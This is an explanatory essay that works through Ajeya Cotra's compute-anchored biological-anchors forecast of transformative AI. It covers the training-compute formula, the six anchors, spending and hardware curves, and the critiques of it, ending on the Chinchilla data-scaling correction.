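# Machine learning practitioners' objections to compute-anchored AI timeline models

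## How a compute-anchored forecast gets from a brain to a date

A compute-anchored model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive from one resource, computation. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, projects how much will be affordable each year, and picks the first year in which that amount is enough. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind and gives a median date of about 2050. Cotra had a degree in electrical engineering and computer science but worked as a generalist research analyst, building quantitative models on whatever subject the foundation needed. People who train machine learning models for a living objected that the report treated AI progress as a matter of buying computers. They said it neglected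 training data, better algorithms, better network designs, and the practical know-how that goes into a training run. The dispute is over whether these critics knew something that Cotra did not and, if so, by how many years it should change the forecast.

Ajeya Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which probably provides most of the money in AI safety, according to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report. The foundation wanted to know whether there was a good case that transformative AI might arrive within ten to twenty years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. To make this measurable, Cotra set the threshold at economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. When she released the draft for comment, she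 described the numbers as "very much in flux" and said that the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional view.

### Terms

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

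Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number done per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, which was about 10^23 for GPT-3. The quantities in this subject span dozens of powers of ten, so people describe them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. Cotra relied mainly on one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted to language models earlier in 2020. A forecaster can use such a formula to estimate from existing models how much data a model a thousand times larger would need. That is a long extrapolation, and Cotra put wide error bars on it.

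Two developers with the same number of chips can get different results if one has better algorithms. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses a hundred times as many FLOP as in 2020, with algorithms that need a tenth as many FLOP for the same performance, effective compute has grown a thousandfold.

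### From the brain to a training run

Forecasts based on the brain predate the 2020 report. In the 1990s, writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, extended the falling price of computers, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, between 2010 and 2030. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra explained that this left out the need to find the right program, without which such a computer is useless. In machine learning, one finds the program through training, so the forecast needs to estimate the cost of training.

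The calculation nevertheless starts with the compute needed to run a model. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had examined how much computation it would take to match the human brain. The central argument is that the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. Nerve cells might also do computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse before it changed the total. Cotra allowed a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty in this estimate, and told Filan it was the most important number to get right because it feeds into every anchor.

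To get from a brain to a machine, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger than a brain, at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in a second, which for a language model means three or four words. The factor of ten balances two guesses. A transformative model need not do everything a person can, which might save one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be worse than nature's by a couple of orders of magnitude. Cotra's examples were cameras, which have fewer effective pixels than eyes, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to make.

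Cotra estimated the number of parameters from the compute needed to run the model. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

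Larger models need more data. In the 2020 report, the number of data points grows as the parameter count to the power of about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. With the constants Cotra used in one worked example, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

What counts as one data point depends on the task. For a language model predicting the next word, it is a word. For a program that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and only then learns whether it won, it is the whole game. For an animal under natural selection, it is a lifetime, in which the animal either reproduces or doesn't. Cotra called the length of a data point the effective horizon length. It is in effect a multiplier on training data, and it grows with how long a model must act before it learns whether it succeeded. In the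 report, Cotra treated everything from one subjective second to several subjective years as plausible and named this as the largest source of uncertainty.

Put together, the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, H the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, P the number of parameters, and K a constant of about 1,700. In the full model, the exponent and the constant are also uncertain.

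Cotra's report illustrates the formula by estimating what it would have cost in 2020 to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. The model might be between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and the horizon would be an hour, or 3,600 seconds. The product is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (The printed line has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the answer matches 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would have cost $200 million. Nobody had spent that much on training a model to do this, which Cotra considered a fair explanation of why no such model existed.

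The brain estimate enters the formula twice, because a larger F also implies a larger P. If the brain does ten times more computation than Carlsmith estimated, the training requirement rises by a factor of about 63.

### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity used to guess how much computation is needed to train transformative AI. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that the resulting figure is roughly right. Three of them use the formula above and differ only in the horizon.

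| Anchor | What it starts from | Median training FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
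| Long horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

A simulation produces the medians by drawing each input from a distribution, so multiplying the central values by hand does not reproduce them exactly. For the medium horizon, with a typical data point of 8.8 hours, the hand calculation gives 2 × 10^35, several times the published figure. This discrepancy is small on a scale that runs from 10^28 to 10^41.

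The lifetime and evolution anchors add up computation directly instead of using the formula. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude because machines have so far needed far more experience than people (GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text), and then by one more after discounting amounts of computation that companies could already afford. For evolution, she assumed that a typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have done 10^25 FLOP every second for roughly 10^16 seconds.

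The genome anchor starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. The genome specifies a brain that can learn, so perhaps training has to set only about 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, which would have a million times fewer parameters than usual for the compute it takes to run. She found a second reading more plausible, in which the genome's size is a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve very long tasks.

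Summaries of the report differ on some of these figures, so the table uses Cotra's own. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's text gives 10^41 and shows the multiplication. A detailed summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also gives 10^41, but it mistakenly swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and misstates their medians as 10^32 and 10^37.

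Combining the six gives one very wide distribution, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude by Cotra's account to Filan. The distribution is conditional on 2020 algorithms. Cotra imagined that researchers had suddenly received some large amount of computation in 2020, and asked whether they could then have trained a transformative model within about two to five years of trying. The rest of the forecast depends on the answer being yes for some amount in the biological range, which Cotra considered 90% likely. A reader who thinks that no such amount would have been enough, because the field still lacked some essential idea, disagrees with the premise, and changing the other inputs won't resolve that disagreement. As Cotra told Filan, someone who puts only 10% on the premise will get a forecast that never rises above about 10% this century.

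### When the computation becomes affordable

The other half of the model estimates how fast computation becomes affordable, based on hardware prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. Cotra gave each of these a single projected curve without a probability distribution, so nearly all the spread in the final forecast comes from uncertainty about how much computation is needed.

*Hardware price.* In the forecast, the cost of a FLOP halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Computing had become cheaper by twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, but the pace seemed to be slowing, so Cotra roughly estimated the limit by assuming half that fall over the next 80.

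*Willingness to spend* is the most a developer would pay for one training run if it believed it had a good shot at an extraordinary system. Cotra expected spending to climb rapidly to about $1 billion by 2025, then more slowly to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or about a trillion dollars. Her baseline in the interview with Filan was a doubling every two and a half years, which would bring spending to the ceiling around 2050. (Epoch AI's summary gives a doubling time of two years.) Some readers told her the ceiling was absurdly high, and others that it was far less than it would be rational to pay for transformative AI.

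Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra assumed that this requirement halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and that the total improvement is capped at two to five orders of magnitude. She allowed the least improvement for the anchors that needed the least computation to begin with. She considered algorithmic progress the weakest of the three inputs.

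For each year, the model multiplies FLOP per dollar, spending and algorithmic progress. The share of the requirements distribution below the result is the probability that transformative AI has become affordable. As a rough example, repeated price halvings would raise FLOP per dollar from 10^17 in 2020 to about 4 × 10^20 in 2050, when a trillion dollars would buy 4 × 10^32 FLOP. Algorithmic progress can multiply this by at most 1,000 for the medium horizon, giving up to 4 × 10^35 effective FLOP, about ten times the medium-horizon median. The three anchors that require the least compute carry 35% of the weight and the medium horizon carries 30%, so the probability by 2050 should be near one half.

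Sources give slightly different figures for the forecast, but the differences are too small to matter. Epoch AI gives the model's output as about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with even odds in 2052. Cotra remembered the even-odds year as 2053 when she spoke to Filan, and said she had rounded it to 2050. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Holden Karnofsky, a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

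The model estimates the year in which one route to transformative AI, training a single enormous network by methods like those of 2020, becomes affordable. Cotra gave reasons why transformative AI might come earlier, for instance through many specialised systems that together have the same effect. She also gave reasons why it might come later, chiefly that developers might have the computation but lack the data or the training environments. On balance, she thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years and understated it beyond about fifty years.

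### What happens when the inputs change

Cotra had the model's spreadsheet open during the interview with Filan and changed the inputs one at a time. Several of her answers concern 2036, the end of a twenty-year window Karnofsky had written about in 2016. The baseline for that year was 20%.

If spending doubles every year instead of every two and a half years, the chance by 2036 rises from 20% to 25%. If developers were already willing to spend $100 billion in 2021, instead of the baseline's $1 billion, the chance within five years rises from 3% to 10%. Later years change less because spending reaches the same ceiling in both cases. Raising that ceiling to 10% of gross domestic product makes no difference until well into the 2030s, because spending doesn't reach even the lower ceiling before then. Removing algorithmic progress cuts the 2036 figure from 20% to 12% and the 2100 figure from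 nearly 80% to 60%.

The weights matter less for the median than one might expect. Cotra tried weighting all the anchors equally, and tried using only the three horizon anchors, and found similar probabilities for the next thirty years as a whole. But equal weights considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years. So disputing the weights may affect the forecast for 2030 much more than the forecast for 2050, and 2030 was nearer to what the foundation cared about.

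Even large changes of this kind move the 2036 figure by single digits. One reason is that the distribution spans 22 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase in affordable computation brings only a small part of it within reach. Cotra tested the effect of no algorithmic progress but, in that conversation, does not seem to have tested progress two or three times faster than she had assumed, a gap that bears on everything the critics said later.

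### The waiting-time formula

For judging a particular objection it helps to have something simpler than the full model. Suppose that the computation needed is a single number and that effective compute grows by the same factor each year. Then:

years to wait = log10(FLOP needed / FLOP available) / log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

The forecast divides the orders of magnitude of compute still to cover by the number covered each year. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP and the medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a gap of eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters of Cotra's school expected compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is 0.556 orders of magnitude. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, closing it takes 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years.

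Counted from 2020, that ends in the early 2040s, about ten years before Cotra's median. Her inputs for the years after 2025 explain most of the difference. The price of compute halves every two and a half years, which contributes a factor of 1.32 a year. Spending doubles every two and a half years, which contributes another 1.32, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years, which contributes 1.41. Together they multiply to about 2.5 a year, so twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. The formula leaves out the fast growth Cotra expected before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the ceilings that later slow growth, which would make it later. It is useful for comparing the sizes of errors but poor for picking a year.

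An error in the estimate of the computation needed adds or removes a fixed number of years. At growth of 3.6 times a year, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years. If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the requirement rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude and the forecast date is a little over three years later. Getting the growth rate wrong scales the whole wait. At 10.7 times a year, the figure Astral Codex Ten gives for actual growth after 2020, the same gap takes 11.7 years instead of 21.6.

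Astral Codex Ten's conclusion from this, that the choice of horizon matters very little compared with an error in algorithmic progress, seems too strong. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6 times a year, growth would take between twelve and thirteen years to cover that distance, somewhat more than the ten years saved by the faster growth. The horizon error looks smaller if one starts from the medium horizon, as Cotra's median roughly does, because the true value can then differ from it by only about half that distance in either direction.

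### Later models of the same family

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor in 2023 in which the rate of progress in hardware and algorithms depends on what AI can do. The 2020 report projects that progress by date alone. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks across the economy, including research on chips and algorithms, so each advance speeds up the next. Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The feedback also brings the forecast date forward, from a median of 2053 to 2043 by Astral Codex Ten's account.

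Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, still projects when a given amount of training compute will become affordable, but it estimates the amount needed from scaling laws for language models instead of from biology. These laws predict how closely a model's next-word predictions will match the statistics of human writing at a given level of training compute. The remaining mismatch determines how much text an ideal judge would have to read, on average, to tell the model's writing from a person's. As training compute grows, the mismatch shrinks and the judge needs longer passages. The argument is that once those passages are as long as a scientific paper, the model can do the work of writing one. The compute at that point serves as an upper bound on what is needed, since there may be ways to build a useful system that take less compute than perfect imitation.

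## Finding which part of the model an objection challenges

A critic can dispute either number in the waiting-time formula, the distance still to cover or the speed of covering it. A critic can also object to the model's structure by denying that dividing distance by speed gives the date at all, or accept the date but say that it belongs to the wrong event. A reader can calculate how far a wrong number moves the forecast, but the effect of a wrong structure is harder to quantify because it lowers trust in the whole calculation without providing a replacement.

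### Sorting an objection

One way to sort objections to Cotra's model is by what would satisfy the critic. If changing values in her spreadsheet would be enough, the critic objects to a number. If not, the objection is to the model's structure or to the question it is meant to answer. A structural critic would be satisfied with the true date of transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, because they object only to how she estimated it. Someone who objects to the question would still want to know the date of a different event.

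| The objection concerns | What to ask the critic | What observation would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Which input is wrong, in which direction, and by what factor? | A measurement of that input |
| The structure | Which step fails, and does that make the date earlier, later or just unknown? | The inputs reach the required level and nothing follows, or the result comes without them |
| The question | Which event matters instead, and how many years separate the two? | One event happens without the other |

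The organisers of the forecasting tournament behind *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* asked forecasters with strong track records for the lowest price of a unit of computing at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They converted the median answers into FLOP per dollar and a doubling time, and compared these with Cotra's values. This is about the best form an objection to a model's numbers can take, because anyone who prefers the tournament's figures can enter them into the model and get a new date.

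Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, objected to what Cotra's framework forecasts. Commenting on her 2020 post *Draft report on AI timelines*, he said that the framework should forecast the point of no return, after which people can no longer steer how AI turns out, instead of transformative AI. Changing the brain estimate would not address this objection. Someone deciding when safety work must be finished may well need the date of the point of no return, which could fall years before transformative AI arrives.

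Some objections seem to challenge one part of the model but actually challenge another. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, relays one from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about Cotra's comparisons of human designs with nature's, such as solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone making them twenty years earlier or later would have got much the same answer. But the model treats the answer as a fact about 2020 algorithms and applies algorithmic progress from that year on.

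This objection challenges the step that ties the input to a year, rather than the input itself. At Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress, a twenty-year error in that step amounts to between 1.7 and 3 orders of magnitude, which would shift the forecast by three to five years at growth of 3.6 times a year. The direction of the shift is unknown, because the comparison might fit the algorithms of 2000, which would make the forecast too late, or those of 2040, which would make it too early. One could check by repeating the comparisons with machines from another decade. If the gap is the same, it doesn't provide evidence about 2020 in particular.

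### Does the forecast just assume Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report is an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that this price will keep falling. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, there will eventually be enough of it for anything, including a rerun of animal evolution.

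It sounds structural, but nostalgebraist made the case by changing a cell in the spreadsheet. With the full projected fall in hardware prices, the model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. With prices falling by a factor of 144 × 6, or 864, it gives 52%. With no improvement in hardware at all, it still gives 34%. (The rise from 34% to 52% comes from the whole factor of 864. It is easy to misread it as the effect of the last factor of six, which would make the model look absurdly sensitive.)

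So the objection concerns a number, the limit on hardware prices, and accepting it makes the forecast later. It has a large effect on the forecast for 2100, more than removing algorithmic progress does, but its effect on the forecast for 2036 should be much smaller. Over the sixteen years to 2036, Cotra's hardware curve contributes about two orders of magnitude, roughly as much as her algorithm curve, and removing the algorithm curve lowered the 2036 figure from 20% to 12%. Hardware also supplies less than a third of the yearly growth in effective compute that she projected after 2025, which is too little to justify the word "wrapper".

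The sign to look for is a flattening in FLOP per dollar, and the rising cost of chip factories might be an early indication of it. A rough calculation in the discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) assumes that a leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, that this cost doubles about every four years, and that the world economy doubles about every twenty-five. On those trends, one factory would cost 1% of world output in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080. Investors would presumably stop funding new factories well before then. This is a serious problem for the model's late-century figures but a minor one for its 2036 figures.

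Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to nostalgebraist in 2026 that he had never entirely understood the objection. He argued that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that this one is useful for calculating a date given its assumptions. He added that advanced AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, and that Cotra's hardware prices had turned out fairly accurate. His point about timing is stronger than his point about background assumptions. The price of hardware, unlike a meteor strike, is a curve in the spreadsheet, and changing it can lower the 2100 figure from 78% to 34%. But a limit reached in the 2050s matters little if the relevant dates are in the 2030s.

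Almost as an aside, nostalgebraist also asked how far to trust the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers. Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander concludes that the Moore's law argument failed and that the question about algorithmic progress turned out to be the one that mattered.

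Nostalgebraist is a practitioner, at least in a broad sense. He had fine-tuned language models to run a chatbot on Tumblr, and in 2020 he published the "logit lens", a way of reading a language model's intermediate predictions layer by layer. But this experience adds little to his two arguments, which deserve the same weight as a careful outsider's. The Moore's law argument requires only the spreadsheet, and if any specialist has an advantage there, it is a chip designer. Experience training models may help a reader see how little one paper on image classifiers can support, but anyone could read Cotra's admission.

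### Bottlenecks other than compute

A more common complaint is that the model ignores every bottleneck except compute. This is true of the spreadsheet, which has no cell for data or skilled staff. Karnofsky grants the point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), writing that the model "acts as if" compute is the only major blocker, "and it probably isn't". Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task that matters.

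The complaint misdescribes the report's text. Cotra named datasets, robustness testing and regulatory compliance as likely short-term bottlenecks, so she expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI by 2025. She described this adjustment in the text but did not include it in the model's calculations.

Kokotajlo thought that even people who say "data is the bottleneck, not compute" could use Cotra's model, which in his view makes hardly any assumptions. They should move much of their probability towards very large training requirements, and replace Cotra's assumption that requirements fall by about an order of magnitude a decade with whatever trend they expect in data gathering. He conceded that this would make the model harder to use and its output more boring. He also concluded that everyone should derive their forecast from some variation on Cotra's model, instead of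 averaging its answer with those of other methods.

Critics can make an objection more useful by putting numbers on it. "Data is the bottleneck" gives no date, but a critic could instead claim that suitable data falls short by a factor of a million and that the shortfall shrinks tenfold every decade. That version implies that the shortfall will close in 60 years, and someone can check the claimed rate after five.

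As arithmetic it has a flaw. Entering a data shortage as extra compute implies that compute can make up for it. In the modified spreadsheet, a tenfold rise in spending would still bring the date forward by nearly two years even if nobody had the data. If both inputs are necessary, the date is the later of two dates, and the probabilities multiply:

P(both ready by year t) = P(compute affordable by t) × P(data ready by t, given affordable compute)

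Suppose a critic accepts Cotra's 47% chance that the necessary compute will be affordable by 2050, and thinks that if it is, there is a 60% chance that suitable data will exist too. Multiplying the two gives 28%. Adding this factor is a small change to the model's structure and leaves the rest of Cotra's work intact.

### Whether a model that absorbs everything predicts anything

Kokotajlo's defence has a weakness. If the framework can accommodate a shortage of data, a shortage of researchers or a regulatory delay by changing its date each time, it is hard to see what could count against it. It would then be compatible with every date, and so would not forecast any.

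An objection can challenge the framework itself or only the estimates Cotra put into it. Her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow was clearly wrong. The framework itself assumes only that enough compute would produce transformative AI with methods like today's, and that better algorithms act like a multiplier on compute. Those assumptions could also be wrong. Performance might stop improving as training runs grow, or a new method might do something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute, in which case no multiplier would describe the gain.

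*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* questions how much the anchors add to the framework. It calls the report the most useful on the subject, but doubts that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, even someone starting from a naive position, because the distribution of requirements is so wide.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a forecaster knew nothing about synapses or nematodes and spread 90% of their probability evenly over 22 orders of magnitude. Each order would get about four percentage points. At the growth Cotra projected after 2025, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of transformative AI would rise by 1.6 points a year. In Cotra's model it rises from 8% in 2030 to 47% in 2050, or about two points a year. The detail about horizons and genomes therefore changes the slope by less than half a point a year. The anchors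 do contribute the two ends of the range, which this forecaster would have no way to set. But most of the forecast comes from the width of the range and the speed of crossing it.

According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), Kokotajlo later improved the model mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required, and estimating this requirement had always been the hard part. The claim that an objection fits into the model is therefore credible only when someone has written down the new distribution and trend before the data comes in; otherwise, no one has answered the objection.

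### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky defended the model but not its exact date. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and expected transformative AI to come from a growing collection of narrower systems instead of one giant training run. He still valued the model because it limits which probabilities a person can reasonably hold.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
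|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument for 2060 is that by then developers will be able to afford extremely large training runs and will have had forty years to work on everything else. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if that were not enough. He would normally express that as a probability of 60% or 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

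This reasoning gives a soft upper bound on the date, because if a compute-heavy route is open by some year, someone will probably have got there by that route or one that needs less compute. It gives no lower bound. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 rests instead on the number of uncertain pieces that would have to come together in fifteen years. He acknowledged in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report gives no affirmative reason to change one's mind to anyone who expects AI soon on unrelated grounds. A practitioner with short timelines could accept the whole bounding argument without changing their forecast. Of the figures in the table, this ceiling has also held up worst. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the range of current forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

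Karnofsky believed that the report's text was consistent with his reading, and part of it is. The model dates only one route, and in passages that he quotes Cotra says that anyone who finds a cheaper one will get there sooner. Taken alone, that would make her probabilities underestimates, and some of the foundation's technical advisers thought they were. But she then weighed the considerations on the other side and concluded that the most reasonable reading was "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", neither conservative nor aggressive. (TAI is transformative AI.)

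Reading the model as an upper bound therefore fits its calculation but not its published median. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, an upper bound of 2050 will have held, while a central estimate of 2050 will have missed by eighteen years. Cotra offered a central estimate, and critics may fairly hold her to it. The distinction may also affect funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he believed that bad timelines had controlled the foundation's funding, and invited readers to prove him wrong. A funder who used 2050 only as an upper bound would have had no reason to neglect earlier dates.

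### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky had made the best-known structural objection four years earlier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with the foundation. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI risk for decades. He and Karnofsky disagree about how much a calculation can establish, but neither trains models for a living.

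Yudkowsky's central claim is that machines will use computation differently from brains, so the quantity Cotra estimated may not apply to the first system that works. He drew a comparison with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had made the same kind of forecast as Kurzweil. Moravec could be right about the biology and his date could still be worthless, because nobody knew that a given amount of compute would produce a given result. When the imagined foundation says that its estimate is only a soft upper bound, Yudkowsky answers that even this assumes the method can work at all, which he thought "probably false". He expected that a GPT model scaled up to human size would mostly stall, and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

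Yudkowsky rejects the step from affordable compute to a working system, but it is not clear which way this objection moves the forecast. If the compute-heavy route wouldn't produce a working system, the upper bound disappears, which by itself would make the forecast later or leave the model without one. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did because he separately believed that researchers would find a better method well before 2050, so a reader could accept his objection to this step and reject his timeline.

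Karnofsky replied that much of the attack was aimed at an assumption the report does not make. He correctly noted that Cotra had a section on transformative AI arriving by a different path. He gave a weaker defense of the step that Yudkowsky actually rejected. He thought that something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender, called his view "tentative and probably true", and noted that neural networks had supplied most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. The two men's disagreement on this step was about how likely scaling was to keep working, and neither had a measurement that could settle it.

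Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. This objection challenges the forecaster, since it implies that the answer would have been the same whatever the inputs. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away and that some people read the same report and concluded fifteen years or less. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, eighteen years away. The law doesn't seem to describe how people used the model very well, but it is still a fair reason to ask how freely the model's inputs could be chosen.

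By 2026 the two sides had some evidence to argue over. Astral Codex Ten holds that no new paradigm has appeared, that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that Yudkowsky was right about the direction because deep learning paid off quickly. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer, is close to a new paradigm. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet progress sped up.

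If test-time compute stood in for a missing factor of ten in training compute, it saved 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra's school expected. A reader replying to the post independently guessed two years. Correcting the growth rates moves the forecast much further. According to Astral Codex Ten, when John Crox put measured values into Davidson's successor model in 2025, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. Wrong numbers, rather than a wrong structure, therefore explain most of the gap between the old forecasts and current ones.

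Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-4 is still hard to score. Later systems went well beyond GPT-4, but their developers had added large amounts of reinforcement learning and test-time compute, so nobody has run the plain scaled-up model he described.

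## Checking the data objection

The complaint that Cotra neglected data can mean three things. Her ratio of data to model size may have been wrong, developers may run out of data, or progress may depend on data quality, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Her model does include data, since two of the four factors in the training formula, K and P^0.8, multiply to give the number of data points. But the formula counts only the computation needed to process them, and assumes the data itself is free, plentiful and all equally good.

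### The ratio of data to model size

Cotra took her ratio from people who trained models professionally. Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. They found that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid overfitting (memorising the examples instead of learning from them). By this rule, the data needed grows as model size to the power 0.74. Cotra used 0.8, and wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that this figure rested largely on Kaplan's results. She also told Filan that older theoretical work had suggested a roughly proportional relationship, or an exponent of about 1.

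In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the relationship again. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the mix of model size and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. To test this they trained Chinchilla, which used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

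The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted shows why size and data should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, re-estimated its constants:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling either quantity doubles the compute. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, doubling either quantity also shrinks its term by about the same proportion, so raising both at similar rates lowers the loss with the least compute.

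The choice of exponent matters more as models grow. Going from 10^11 parameters, a little below GPT-3, to 10^15 has these effects:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues | about 900-fold |
| 0.8 | Cotra's central value | about 1,600-fold |
| 1 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 10,000-fold |

Cotra's error is a factor of about six, measured from the exponent of 0.8 that she used. It would be eleven if she had copied Kaplan's exponent. Comparing the ratios directly gives a factor of about nine. For her central model, with 3 × 10^14 parameters, Cotra's constants give 6.5 × 10^14 data points, while 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15.

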